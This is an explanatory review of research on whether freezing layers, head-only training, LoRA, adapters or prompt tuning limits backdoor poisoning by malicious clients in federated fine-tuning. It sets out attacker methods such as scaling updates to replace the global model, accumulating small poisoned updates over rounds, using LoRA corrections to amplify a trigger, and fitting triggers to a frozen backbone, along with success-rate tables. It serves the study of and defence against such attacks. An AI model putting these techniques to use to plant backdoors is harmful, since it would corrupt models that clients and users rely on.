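# Does freezing most transformer layers limit backdoor poisoning in federated fine-tuning?

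## What is frozen, and what does a backdoor do, in federated fine-tuning?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with the participants, called clients, which might be phones, hospitals or factories. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the changed parameters to a central server, which combines them. Federated fine-tuning does the same with a model already trained on a large general dataset, to adapt it to a narrower task. Because the server never receives the clients' data, it cannot check what they trained on. A malicious client can exploit this to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a pattern the attacker chose. The model works normally on other inputs.

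Clients often train a small part of the model and freeze the rest, mainly to save memory and bandwidth. Some argue that freezing also protects against backdoors because it leaves an attacker little to change. Whether it does depends on what freezing holds fixed and on what counts as protection, since a backdoor that clients learn slowly may still be strong, long-lasting or hard to detect.

### One round of training

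McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the standard procedure, federated averaging or FedAvg. At the start of round $t$ the server picks a random set of clients $S_t$ and sends them the current global parameters $w_t$. Each selected client $k$ runs ordinary gradient descent for a few passes over its $n_k$ local examples and arrives at its own version, $w_{t+1}^k$. The server then takes the average, weighted by the number of examples:

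$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

where $n$ is the number of examples that the selected clients hold between them. Averaging the parameters of separately trained networks sounds as if it should fail, and it can. When McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit-recognition networks that had started from different random values, the result was bad. When both had started from the same values, the average had a lower loss than either parent. In fine-tuning, the pre-trained model supplies the common start.

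It is often easier to think in terms of updates, $\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$. Vuillod, Moëllic and Dutertre (2025), in *Watch Out for the Lifespan*, use this form and count every client equally:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{\lambda}{|S_t|} \sum_{k \in S_t} \Delta_k$$

Here $\lambda$ is a step size that the server sets. The two formulas agree when $\lambda = 1$ and the local datasets are the same size. The second formula shows that the server averages only the trainable parameters and keeps its own copy of the frozen ones, so a malicious client that retrains a frozen layer cannot pass the change on.

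### What a malicious client can do

The simplest attack poisons the data. Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Federated Art Chase*, give an example with ten clients who hold hand-drawn sketches in ten classes. A malicious client picks out sketches that do not show donuts, amounting to 20% of its training data. It paints the same 32-pixel white pattern into the bottom-right corner of each, and relabels them all as donuts. After that it follows the protocol. Its remaining sketches keep their correct labels, so training pushes the model to do two things at once. Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, write the combined objective as

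$$\mathcal{L}(f(x), y) + \mathcal{L}(f(x^*), y_b)$$

in which $x$ is a clean input with its true label $y$, $x^*$ is an input with the trigger in it, and $y_b$ is the output the attacker wants.

A client can also tamper with the update itself. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) points out that an attacker who has compromised a device controls its training software as well as its data, and can alter the finished weights before uploading them. Suppose ten equally weighted clients take part in a round. Averaging divides each update by ten, which removes most of a poisoned update's effect. A client can cancel the division by first multiplying its update by ten. Near the end of training, the honest updates roughly cancel out, so the new global model is close to the attacker's. The paper calls this model replacement. In its image-classification test, an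 attacker with 1% of the clients did as well by this method as a data poisoner with 20%.

*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) treats model replacement as a less realistic threat than malicious clients who submit poisoned updates round after round. A server can also clip updates, shrinking any that are longer than a set limit, which limits how much an attacker can gain by multiplying its update. Vuillod and colleagues clip updates in all their experiments.

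The default threat model from here on is an attacker who controls a minority of the clients, with an honest server and a clean pre-trained model. Vuillod and colleagues use such a set-up, in which 5 of 100 clients are malicious and each poisons a quarter of its data, so about 1.25% of all the training data is poisoned. The server draws ten clients at random each round, so about 42% of the rounds during the attack include at least one malicious client. Two later sections relax these assumptions. The server may be malicious, as in *When the Aggregator Cheats* (Zhu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), where it fine-tunes a backdoor into the finished model just before release, or the pre-trained weights may already be poisoned.

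### How to measure a backdoor

The trigger is the pattern, word or phrase that activates the backdoor. Vuillod and colleagues use a red 5-by-5-pixel square in the top left corner of an image. In text, a rare string such as "cf" can be the trigger. Some triggers require no change to the input. For example, one of the backdoors that Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted made a classifier label green cars as birds.

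Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs for which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. A clean model still scores above zero because some of its ordinary mistakes match the target. Perifanis and Pavlidis found a background rate of 0.42% after training without an attacker. They excluded real donuts, the target class, from the test because correct answers on them would have counted as attack successes. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. An attacker wants to preserve it because a visible drop would reveal the attack.

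Neither number has much meaning in federated training without a date attached. The attack window is the span of rounds in which malicious clients take part, for example the first 30 rounds of a run of 1,500. Vuillod and colleagues define convergence time as the first round at which ASR (or clean accuracy) passes a set level, and lifespan as the last round at which ASR is still above one. For a level of 60%,

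$$l_{60\%} = \max\{\,t : \mathrm{ASR}(w_t) > 60\%\,\}$$

This definition counts lifespan from the start of training, so if the attack window closed at round 200, a lifespan of 300 rounds means that the backdoor outlived the attack by 100 rounds. A run that stops at round 1,500 cannot show a longer lifespan. Because only the last crossing counts, the definition ignores temporary dips like the one in the image experiments of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, where backdoor accuracy fell soon after the attack and then rose again.

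Convergence time, ASR and lifespan measure how fast clients learn a backdoor, how strong it becomes and how long it lasts. None of them measures whether the server could have spotted the malicious updates.

### Why honest training can erase a backdoor

After the attack window ends, only honest clients contribute updates. Their data contain no examples that train the model to respond to the trigger, and their updates keep changing parameters that this response depends on, so the response tends to decay as a side effect. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, the same process by which a network loses an old task while learning a new one.

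How fast a backdoor decays depends on how much honest updates change the parameters that hold it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues saw this in a model that predicts the next word a user will type. Word embeddings, the vectors that represent individual words, made up 94% of its weights, and each client updated only the embeddings of words in its own text. A backdoor tied to a rare sentence was therefore stored in weights that few clients updated. Backdoors tied to common sentences faded sooner. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suspect that honest clients had similar sentences in their data and so trained directly against the backdoor.

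Freezing could therefore slow both the attacker's learning and the later honest training that overwrites the backdoor. Vuillod and colleagues report that LoRA rank, which also restricts training, affects both.

### What each fine-tuning method holds fixed

Most current language models and many image classifiers are transformers. A transformer passes its input through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the input, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. Attention uses four weight matrices: query, key, value and output. In a classifier, the last block produces a list of numbers that describes the input, called its features. A final layer, the head, turns the features into a score for each class.

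**Full fine-tuning** trains everything. No stored weight is safe from change, and every block can come to compute something new.

**Training the last few layers** freezes the blocks below some cut. The frozen blocks compute the same thing as before, while the blocks above can learn new features from their output. The "last few" layers can make up much of the network. In *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019) tried different cuts in a 12-layer language model on 17 text-classification tasks, and the best choices trained 53% of the network on average.

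**Head-only training** freezes everything below the head, so this backbone is a fixed function $f$. An input $x$ has features $h = f(x)$, and the clients train only $W$ and $b$ in the class scores $Wh + b$. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022), which calls the method linear probing, describes it as inheriting the pre-trained features, whereas full fine-tuning alters them. Because the features are fixed, Perifanis and Pavlidis computed them once per image and trained the head on the stored results. Adding a trigger to an image changes its features, but no client can influence how they change. A malicious client can only change how the head maps features to class scores. If the backbone has normalisation layers that keep running averages of the data, those averages must also stay fixed.

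**Adapters** are small new modules between frozen layers. Houlsby and colleagues put two in each transformer block. Each module reduces a vector of width $d$ to a smaller width $m$, applies a nonlinear function, expands the result back to width $d$ and adds it to the original vector. The modules initially change almost nothing, but training can make them alter what passes between layers anywhere in the network. The original attention and feed-forward weights stay fixed, although Houlsby and colleagues also train the normalisation parameters and the head.

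**LoRA**, short for low-rank adaptation, comes from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*. It leaves a pre-trained weight matrix $W$ frozen and adds a trainable correction beside it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, where the rank $r$ is small. $B$ starts at zero, so at first the model behaves exactly like the pre-trained one. The rank limits how varied the correction can be. At rank 2, $A$ reduces each incoming vector to two numbers, and the correction to that layer's output depends only on those two numbers.

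The stored $W$ stays frozen, but the layer computes with $W + BA$, and the clients control $BA$. LoRA can therefore alter every layer it is attached to, and layers without it receive altered inputs. After training, an operator can add $BA$ into $W$ and store a single matrix, so the deployed weights differ from the pre-trained ones. Vuillod and colleagues use an initialization scheme called PiSSA, which moves the largest components of $W$ into the trainable matrices and freezes only the remainder. They also ran the standard version and saw no difference that would change their conclusions.

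In the federated scheme that Zhu and colleagues describe, the server averages the $A$ matrices and the $B$ matrices separately, so the global correction is generally not the average of the clients' corrections. With two clients, the product of the averages is $\frac{1}{4}(B_1A_1 + B_1A_2 + B_2A_1 + B_2A_2)$, which includes terms that combine one client's $B$ with the other's $A$.

**Prompt tuning** freezes the entire network and trains only a few input vectors placed before the real input. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) distinguish it from adapters, which modify the function the network computes, whereas a prompt only adds to that function's input. The features of the real input can still shift, because every later position can attend to the prompt.

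### A worked count

Vuillod and colleagues fine-tune a vision transformer, an image classifier with 12 blocks, a width of 768 and 85.9 million parameters. They attach LoRA to the query and value matrices, each 768 by 768. At rank $r$, LoRA adds $768r + 768r = 1{,}536r$ trainable parameters per matrix, or $36{,}864r$ across the 24 matrices in the 12 blocks. A head for ten classes adds $768 \times 10 + 10 = 7{,}690$. At rank 2, the total is $73{,}728 + 7{,}690 = 81{,}418$ trainable parameters.

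The table compares this with the other methods on the same model, including the ten-class head in each case. The adapter row assumes a bottleneck width of 64, and the prompt row assumes 20 vectors.

| Method | Trainable parameters | Share of 85.9 million | Blocks that can compute something new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head-only | 7,690 | 0.009% | none |
| Prompt tuning | 23,050 | 0.03% | none, but their inputs change |
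| LoRA, rank 2 | 81,418 | 0.09% | all 12 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 302,602 | 0.35% | all 12 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 1,187,338 | 1.4% | all 12 |
| Adapters | about 2.4 million | 2.8% | all 12 |
| Last two blocks | about 14.2 million | 17% | the last 2 |
| Full fine-tuning | 85.9 million | 100% | all 12 |

Rank-2 LoRA trains about 1/170 as many parameters as the last two blocks contain, but it modifies blocks as early as the first. So the number of trainable parameters is a poor guide to which features a malicious client can alter.

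## Why should freezing most layers make poisoning harder?

The best argument for freezing as a defence is about features, and the number of parameters plays little part in it. It has four steps:

1. In full fine-tuning, clients can change every parameter, including those in the earliest layers.
2. A backdoor works only if something in the network responds to the trigger, so the attacker needs a trigger detector.
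3. A frozen backbone cannot learn one.
4. The attacker must therefore rely on features that the pre-trained model already computes, and these may respond to the trigger only weakly.

*Evaluating Backdoor Attacks Over Centralized and Distributed Medical Image Processing*, a master's thesis (Coduri, 2025), gives the fullest explanation. Coduri trained two models to sort brain scans into three kinds of tumour and a no-tumour class. A tenth of the training images carried a small white square and the label "no tumour". The models labelled almost every tumour scan with the square as tumour-free when all layers were trainable, but fewer than half when only the classifier was. Coduri argues that full fine-tuning let the early filters, which respond to small local patterns, become dedicated "trigger detectors", whereas the frozen filters kept producing generic features, from which the classifier had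 to pick out the trigger.

Perifanis and Pavlidis state the same premise for federated training. They argue that a backdoor on a frozen backbone can succeed only if the trigger moves an image's features in a direction that a linear head can associate with the target class. They say this is harder for the attacker than poisoning a network trained from scratch, which could learn to detect the trigger. Full fine-tuning lies somewhere between the two, because the network can learn to detect the trigger but starts from the same features as the frozen model and may train for only a few rounds.

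A cruder version of the argument, based on parameter count, is that a small, constrained update gives an attacker little to work with. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, calls this an unstated assumption and disputes it. Zhu and colleagues come close to endorsing it when they suggest that having few trainable parameters limits a model's capacity to absorb a backdoor.

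An early federated result seemed to support both versions. In *FedPrompt*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2022) had ten clients tune 20 prompt vectors, about 0.01% of the parameters, on frozen language models. They found that ordinary data poisoning could not reliably tie a trigger word to the target label, and concluded that the method was robust. But the attackers changed only their training data, and the researchers acknowledge that a malicious client can do much more.

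### The condition for a linear head

For head-only training, a little algebra makes the argument exact. Let $h$ be the features of a clean input whose true class is $y$. Adding the trigger changes the features to $h + \delta$, where the frozen backbone alone determines the shift $\delta$. The head gives each class $c$ the score $w_c \cdot h + b_c$. For the attacker's target class $t$ to beat the true class on the triggered input, the head must satisfy

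$$(w_t - w_y)\cdot(h + \delta) + b_t - b_y > 0$$

With more than two classes, $t$ must beat the others as well, but the true class is usually the strongest rival. The part of the expression that does not involve the trigger is the clean margin,

$$m = (w_t - w_y)\cdot h + b_t - b_y$$

which is negative when the model prefers the true class to the target. The condition then becomes

$$(w_t - w_y)\cdot\delta > -m$$

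So the trigger's contribution has to exceed the model's existing margin for the right answer. The attacker can increase that contribution through the weights, but can change $\delta$ for a given trigger only by training the backbone.

Suppose the clean margin is $-4$, and the trigger shifts the features by 0.5 along a direction in which clean features have no component. Call the component of $w_t - w_y$ along that direction the trigger weight. The attack succeeds only if $0.5 \times \text{trigger weight} > 4$, so the trigger weight must exceed 8. If training the backbone enlarges the shift to 4, a trigger weight above 1 is enough.

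The larger shift also makes the weight easier to learn. Perifanis and Pavlidis write out the gradient for the head. For one example with features $h$ and label $y$, it is

$$(p - e_y)\,h^\top$$

where $p$ lists the model's class probabilities and $e_y$ has a 1 in the position of the correct label and zeros elsewhere. A poisoned example therefore changes the trigger weight by an amount proportional to the shift. The weight's effect on the score is again proportional to the shift, so under plain gradient descent the attacker's progress grows with its square. A shift eight times as large closes the gap about 64 times as fast. Adam, the optimiser that Perifanis and Pavlidis use, rescales each step and so brings the ratio closer to eight. Either way, a small fixed shift slows the attack down, and Perifanis and Pavlidis put the slow growth of their own backdoor down to the frozen backbone.

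The condition also shows that a backdoor needs a trigger detector only in a loose sense. The trigger must change the features for a head to respond to it, but the change can be spread across so many features that inspecting them one by one would not reveal a detector. For example, if the trigger shifts each of 100 unused features by 0.05, the shift has a total length of 0.5, and a weight of just over 0.8 on each feature meets the condition.

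An attack also doesn't have to succeed on every input. At a shift of 0.5, an image with a clean margin of $-2$ flips once the trigger weight passes 4, while an image with a margin of $-6$ needs a weight above 12. ASR on a frozen backbone can therefore climb gradually as the weight grows, starting with the images the model is least certain about.

### What nine benign clients change

Suppose ten equally weighted clients train this head for one round, one of them is malicious, and the trigger weight starts at zero. Clean inputs have no component along the trigger's direction, so they contribute nothing to the gradient there, and the nine benign clients return a trigger weight of zero. If the attacker returns $a$, the average is $a/10$, so averaging multiplies the weight the attacker needs by ten. To push the global weight above 8 in that round, the attacker must send more than 80. With the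 enlarged shift, the global weight only has to exceed 1, so the attacker must send more than 10.

An attacker can reach such values by scaling up its finished update, as in model replacement. This works better than raising the learning rate during local training, which Bagdasaryan and colleagues warn makes the network forget. They recommend lowering the rate instead.

A patient attacker does not need to send large values. Benign clients have no gradient along the unused direction, so under plain gradient descent they return the weight unchanged. If the attacker adds 2 to the weight in every round, the global weight rises by 0.2 per round, reaching 1 after five rounds and 8 after 40. Honest training does not remove the weight after the attacker leaves. In this idealised case, the frozen backbone makes the backdoor slower to learn but does not make it fade sooner. Real clean data would probably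 have a small component along the trigger's direction, and weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at each step, would also weaken the backdoor.

In one respect, this comparison makes full fine-tuning look easier to poison than it is, because it assumes the attacker achieves the larger shift without interference. In a real federation, the attacker's changes to the backbone are also averaged with those of nine honest clients training the same layers. In Coduri's federated experiments, with every layer trainable and one of four clients malicious, ASR stayed between 29% and 69%, although the attacker had poisoned between 7.5% and 22.5% of all the training data. When a single party trained on all the data, poisoning 10% gave an ASR of about 99%. Coduri used lower learning rates in the federated runs, so averaging may not explain the whole difference.

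### When clean data leave room for a backdoor

The worked example depends on a direction that clean inputs never use. Manoj and Blum (2021) turned this idea into a theorem in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*. They define memorization capacity as the number of separate sets of abnormal inputs to which a class of models can assign arbitrary labels while still classifying normal data correctly. A successful backdoor attack exists if this capacity is at least one for the sets of inputs that the available triggers can produce, while no attack can meet their criteria for success if it is zero.

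If a linear classifier has $d$ features, clean data vary in only $s$ dimensions, and the attacker can add any vector to the features, the capacity is at least $d - s$. When $d$ is large enough compared with $s$, even a randomly chosen direction works as a trigger with high probability, so the attacker does not need to know what the clean data look like. The head in *Federated Art Chase* takes 1,280 features and separates ten classes of simple sketches, which could leave many directions unused.

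A linear classifier can also have zero capacity. Manoj and Blum prove that this can happen when clean data fill a convex region of the feature space and triggered inputs fall inside it. Any change to the classifier that gives the triggered inputs the attacker's label then misclassifies some clean inputs too. This does not stop an attacker who will accept lower clean accuracy, because Manoj and Blum's criteria require a backdoor to leave clean accuracy almost unchanged.

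These theorems fit a frozen backbone imperfectly, because a malicious client can add a white square to an image but cannot add an arbitrary vector to the image's features. A more general result from Manoj and Blum covers fixed features but sets stricter conditions on the trigger. The trigger must leave the features that clean data use unchanged, and it must move at least one unused feature in a consistent direction for every input. A real trigger will rarely meet these conditions exactly, because it will usually disturb some of the features that clean data use, and its effect will vary from image to image.

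The theorems also assume that training continues until the model fits every example, including the poisoned ones. Under that assumption, whether the backdoor succeeds depends on the number of poisoned examples, even if they are a vanishingly small share of the data. Federated fine-tuning often stops long before that point. Frozen features can therefore support a strong backdoor, but the gradient calculation shows why a fixed number of rounds may not be enough to learn it.

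One of their results does favour the defender. Suppose the trigger moves an input by no more than the clean data's distance from the decision boundary, and the learner limits the length of its weight vector to match. With enough poisoned examples in the training set, no permitted classifier can then fit all the data with the required margin. Similarly, in the worked example, capping the trigger weight at 5 blocks the attack when the shift is 0.5, because the attack then needs a weight above 8. The cap no longer blocks the attack once a trained backbone has enlarged the shift to 4. Freezing the backbone and limiting the head's weights would therefore protect better together than either does alone.

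### Counting parameters

None of these conditions involves the number of trainable parameters, and Coduri's results show that this number can be a very poor guide to how hard a model is to poison. The models are VGG-16, a large image network with most of its parameters in its classifier, and MobileNetV2, a small one designed for phones. In all four cases, a single party trained the model with 10% of the images poisoned.

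| Model | Layers trained | Trainable parameters | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | classifier only | about 5,100 | 30.68% | 78.57% |
| MobileNetV2 | all | 2.2 million | 98.90% | 97.10% |
| VGG-16 | classifier only | 120 million | 9.27% | 89.24% |
| VGG-16 | all | 134 million | 99.89% | 80.17% |

The VGG-16 classifier had the lowest ASR of the four, even though it has more than 50 times as many parameters as all of MobileNetV2. It is also more powerful than the linear head analysed above because it has three layers, but it could not change the features it received. Some of the 30.68% for the MobileNetV2 classifier may be unrelated to the trigger, because that model misclassified about a fifth of clean scans.

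Coduri writes that the classifier alone lacks the capacity to memorise the trigger. That is hard to believe of a classifier with 120 million parameters. A better explanation is that the trigger shifts the frozen features only weakly. Coduri also tried a wide range of learning rates, and none produced a classifier with both high clean accuracy and a high attack success rate.

Coduri could raise the ASR of classifier-only models by poisoning much more of the data, but clean accuracy then fell. Coduri takes this as a sign that the classifier was learning the trigger at the expense of medical features. In the most extreme federated runs, all four clients poisoned 90% of their data. ASR reached 100%, but clean accuracy fell to 30.9%, the share of tumour-free scans in the test set, because the model classified every scan as tumour-free, with or without the white square. High ASR is evidence of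 a backdoor only when the model behaves differently without the trigger, so these runs don't demonstrate one. A server with a few clean test images would detect this failure.

Results for language models are mixed. Zhu and colleagues, who treat the server as the attacker, compared full fine-tuning with LoRA at ranks 1,024 and 512. On mental-health questions, ASR for LLaMA-3.1-8B fell from 100% to 93% and then 72% as the number of trainable parameters shrank. They attribute the drop at rank 512 partly to limited capacity, but they also report that models at that rank were harder to train in general. For Qwen3-8B, ASR on the same questions rose from 75% to 92% and then 95%. Each test set had only 100 examples, so small differences mean little, but a 20-point rise does not fit a general rule that training fewer parameters produces weaker backdoors.

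The number of trainable parameters does matter. In Lelle's experiments, lowering the LoRA rank weakened the backdoor while leaving clean accuracy almost unchanged, so a tight enough limit can constrain an attacker before it hurts the task. But the limit has to restrict the right layers. *Exploiting Layer-Specific Vulnerabilities to Backdoor Attack in Federated Learning* (2026) reports that a few critical layers can carry a backdoor, so an attacker may have little use for most of the parameters that full fine-tuning makes trainable.

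Trainable parameters can also help the defender, because honest clients train them too and may later overwrite an attacker's trigger detector. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) considers a pre-trained model that already contains a backdoor and argues that full fine-tuning on clean data erases more of it than LoRA does, because full fine-tuning overwrites the poisoned weights directly.

### Choosing a trigger that the features already represent

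The argument for freezing assumes a fixed trigger, but an attacker can choose one that suits the frozen layers. A small white square on a brain scan may be a poor match for features learned from ordinary photographs. But for the classifier that labelled green cars as birds, a backbone trained on photographs probably represents both greenness and cars already, so the head only has to combine them. Suitable triggers are even easier to find in text, because a language model starts by assigning each token (a word or piece of a word) its own vector. Even a rare string such as "cf" is distinct from other strings before fine-tuning begins.

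An attacker can also search for a suitable trigger. Freezing prevents clients from enlarging the backbone's response to a particular trigger, but it also gives them a fixed backbone, identical on every client, to optimise against. A malicious client can run this backbone privately and adjust the trigger until the features move towards the target class. *ShadowFPT* (2026) uses this method against federated prompt tuning, so most of its attack lies in the trigger and only a small part in the update the client uploads. In the worked example, a trigger that produced a shift of 4 would help the attacker as much as a trained backbone.

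This weakens the last step of the argument more than the others. An attacker facing a frozen backbone must use existing features, but how much that limits the attack depends on the trigger, and testing one arbitrary pixel pattern is not enough to determine this.

### Why LoRA falls outside the derivation

The linear-head condition holds $\delta$ fixed. LoRA does not, because its corrections let clients train the features' response to the trigger.

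A correction of rank 1 is enough to show this. Take a layer that passes the trigger's direction $u$, a vector of length 1, through unchanged, and suppose the trigger contributes 0.5 along it. Let clients learn $A = u^\top$ and $B = 7u$. For an incoming vector $v$, the correction adds

$$BAv = 7\,(u \cdot v)\,u$$

It adds $7 \times 0.5 = 3.5$ to the shift on a triggered input, bringing the shift to 4, and adds nothing on a clean input with no component along $u$. The attacker has enlarged the shift as much as full fine-tuning did in the worked example, without changing any stored weights.

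LoRA in early layers is especially useful for planting a backdoor. The first block of a vision transformer works on patches that are still close to raw pixels, so it can easily detect a small square that later layers would mostly discard. A single low-rank correction cannot reproduce every change that full fine-tuning could make, but responding to one trigger may require only a small change.

Rank still matters because the backdoor and the real task share it. At rank 1, a correction that amplifies the trigger uses all of a layer's rank, whereas rank 16 or 32 may be enough for both. This would fit Lelle's finding that ASR rises with rank. A rank too low for the backdoor at one layer may still be enough overall, since an attacker can spread the backdoor over many layers.

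Adapters raise the same difficulty, and a tuned prompt can also shift the features of the real input. The algebra for a linear head therefore does not apply to most parameter-efficient methods. Federated LoRA may also have a weakness that full fine-tuning does not. *Low Rank Comes with Low Security* (2026) describes an attack that exploits the server's separate averaging of the $A$ and $B$ matrices.

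### Two meanings of preserved features

Supporters of freezing often say that it preserves the model's feature extraction. This can mean that the features still work for the real task, which keeps clean accuracy high, or that they have not acquired a new response to the trigger. The security argument depends on the second meaning, and high clean accuracy does not show that the trigger response is absent.

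A successful backdoor is supposed to leave clean accuracy intact. Coduri's fully fine-tuned MobileNetV2 classified 97.10% of clean scans correctly but labelled 98.90% of triggered tumour scans as tumour-free. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, which described linear probing as inheriting pre-trained features, deals with accuracy on unfamiliar data, so its argument for leaving features unchanged provides little evidence about triggers.

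A direct test would compare the shift a trigger causes before and after fine-tuning. The two shifts are identical by construction in head-only training, but they can differ with LoRA, adapters or full fine-tuning, so the test has to measure both.

Coduri's heatmaps come close to such a test. They use Grad-CAM, which shows which regions of an image most influenced the model's output. For the same triggered scan, the fully fine-tuned MobileNetV2 relied heavily on the white square, while the classifier-only version gave it much less weight. That fits the idea that full fine-tuning built a detector for the square. But Grad-CAM starts from the class score and works back, so its heatmap depends on the classifier as well as the features. A faint response could mean that the frozen features barely responded to the square, or that they did respond but the classifier had not learned to use them. In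 the second case, more rounds of poisoning could still produce a working backdoor.

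## Do backdoors still take when only a few layers are trained or shared?

In federated training, a backdoor can take hold even when clients train only the last layer. With an ordinary trigger, the model learns the backdoor slowly and often incompletely, but a trigger designed around the frozen layers works much better. Most of the evidence comes from convolutional image models and may not apply to transformers.

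### A slow backdoor in a sketch classifier

Perifanis and Pavlidis attacked a small version of MobileNetV4, a convolutional network for phones. They fine-tuned all 970,762 parameters centrally on 40,000 sketches, reaching 97.5% test accuracy. They then froze everything below the head and gave the model to ten clients, each with between 1,015 and 1,890 other sketches. All ten clients trained the head's 12,810 parameters, 1.32% of the network, in each of 50 rounds, and the server averaged their heads with FedAvg.

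Each malicious client poisoned a fifth of its training sketches with the white corner pattern.

| Malicious clients | Share of all training sketches with the trigger | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 0.42% | 97.64% |
| 1 of 10 | 2.0% | 0.73% | 97.64% |
| 3 of 10 | 6.8% | 21.87% | 97.34% |
| 5 of 10 | 10.0% | 31.27% | 97.10% |
| all 10 | 20.0% | 54.71% | 96.84% |

A lone attacker barely raised the backdoor's success rate, from 0.42% to 0.73%. That is a difference of 14 of the 4,500 test images, and Perifanis and Pavlidis ran each configuration only once. With three attackers, the backdoor worked on about a fifth of triggered sketches, while clean accuracy fell by 0.3 percentage points. A server that monitored only clean accuracy would probably have missed the attack.

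ASR was still rising when training ended. With five malicious clients, it rose from 27.31% to 31.27% over the last ten rounds. With ten malicious clients, it passed 50% only at round 38. No run reached 80%, but 50 rounds were too few to show where ASR would have levelled off.

The run with ten malicious clients is unrealistic, but it had no honest clients to dilute the attack, so averaging can't explain why the backdoor was only half effective after 50 rounds. Clean accuracy in that run fell to 95.88% at round 10 and then partly recovered. Perifanis and Pavlidis attribute the recovery to the head learning to tell triggered sketches from clean ones. If they are right, the frozen features do reflect the corner pattern, as the condition for a linear head requires, and the head needs time to learn to use it.

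Label flipping, in which malicious clients relabel every circle as a donut and use no trigger, was also tested. Five malicious clients who held 21.4% of the circles had no effect, because the honest clients' circles taught the model the correct answer. The same five clients planted a backdoor with a 31% success rate using triggers on only 10% of the data. Honest clients had no sketches with the corner pattern to counteract the poisoned ones.

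*Federated Art Chase* has no full fine-tuning arm, so it cannot show how much of the slowness in learning the trigger came from freezing.

### Training every layer or only the classifier

Coduri's master's thesis makes the missing comparison between training every layer and training only the classifier, also on convolutional networks. Four clients trained VGG-16 or MobileNetV2 on brain scans for 20 rounds, with the same white square and "no tumour" target as in the single-party tests. Each network used the same learning rate in both settings. The table covers runs in which the clients had similar data and each malicious client poisoned 30% of its own data.

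| Model | Malicious clients | ASR, all layers | ASR, classifier only | Clean accuracy, all layers | Clean accuracy, classifier only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 1 of 4 | 33.8% | 8.3% | 92.1% | 84.7% |
| VGG-16 | 2 of 4 | 99.1% | 14.0% | 91.6% | 81.8% |
| VGG-16 | 4 of 4 | 99.8% | 41.6% | 92.2% | 76.4% |
| MobileNetV2 | 1 of 4 | 58.7% | 19.9% | 97.9% | 72.8% |
| MobileNetV2 | 2 of 4 | 92.8% | 34.8% | 97.3% | 68.7% |
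| MobileNetV2 | 4 of 4 | 97.1% | 55.5% | 97.3% | 60.4% |

Freezing the feature layers lowered ASR in every row of the table, with the largest drop when two clients were malicious. As in the single-party tests, some of the remaining ASR is probably ordinary error, so freezing may protect better than these figures indicate.

However, the frozen models had not finished learning their real task. Without an attack, the federated MobileNetV2 classifier reached 74.1% clean accuracy, compared with 91.0% when one party trained the same classifier on all the data for 50 epochs (passes through the data). Since the federated classifier was still far from its best at recognising tumours, it may also have had much left to learn about the trigger. Coduri's figures therefore show that the backdoor was much weaker after 20 rounds, but not how strong it would eventually become. Slow training may not be the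 whole explanation, since higher learning rates in the single-party tests did not produce a classifier that was both accurate and strongly backdoored, though those runs lasted only ten epochs.

The benefit of freezing also depends on how many clients are malicious. Coduri repeated the experiments with clients that held different mixes of tumour types. When one of four clients was malicious and poisoned 30% of its data, VGG-16's ASR was 18.7% if clients trained every layer and 9.3% if they trained only the classifier. At 90% poisoning, the figures were 19.0% and 16.7%. The three honest clients already kept the ASR low, and freezing added little protection.

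Coduri suggests that a server could detect a backdoor in a classifier-only model by the accompanying drop in clean accuracy. The sketch experiment casts doubt on that, because clean accuracy fell by about half a percentage point when five malicious clients reached an ASR of 31%. Coduri's MobileNetV2 lost more than five points at an ASR of 35%.

The difference probably comes from the backbones. Perifanis and Pavlidis had fine-tuned theirs on sketches, so its features separated the ten classes well and the model could learn a backdoor alongside the real task. Coduri's backbones had been trained only on general photographs and separated the tumours less well, so the model had to use the same features for the trigger and the task. A frozen backbone that suits its task may therefore also make a backdoor easier to hide.

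### A trigger fitted to the frozen features

Both experiments used a white pattern as the trigger, without tailoring it to what the backbone responds to. *Let's focus* (Arazzi, Koffas and colleagues, 2026) tested an attacker who designs the trigger for the backbone. It used federated transfer learning, in which a server trains a feature extractor on public data and freezes it, and the clients train only the classification layers on top. For images, the extractor was ResNet-18, another convolutional network, with a classifier of two or four layers.

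Arazzi and colleagues used half of each training set as the public data and divided the rest among the clients. The main tests had ten clients, one of them malicious, and about 1% of the training images carried a trigger. The attacker knew the frozen extractor and had the public data. Arazzi and colleagues acknowledge that this setting favours the attacker, because the public data came from the same source as the clients' own.

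The attack first uses an explanation method to estimate how much each part of an input contributed to the model's answer. It then covers the region that contributed most with a pattern that makes the model respond much as it does to the target class. The pattern comes from dataset distillation, which compresses many training examples into a few synthetic ones.

| Trigger | CIFAR-10 (objects) | CINIC-10 (objects) | SVHN (house numbers) | GTSRB (traffic signs) |
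|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four simple patterns | 1.0–2.6% | 1.7–4.8% | 1.2–1.4% | 0.5–4.7% |
| A3FL, an earlier attack that also optimises its trigger | 31.2% | 24.3% | 10.0% | 10.1% |
| Fitted trigger over the main features | 91.1% | 71.1% | 76.6% | 68.5% |

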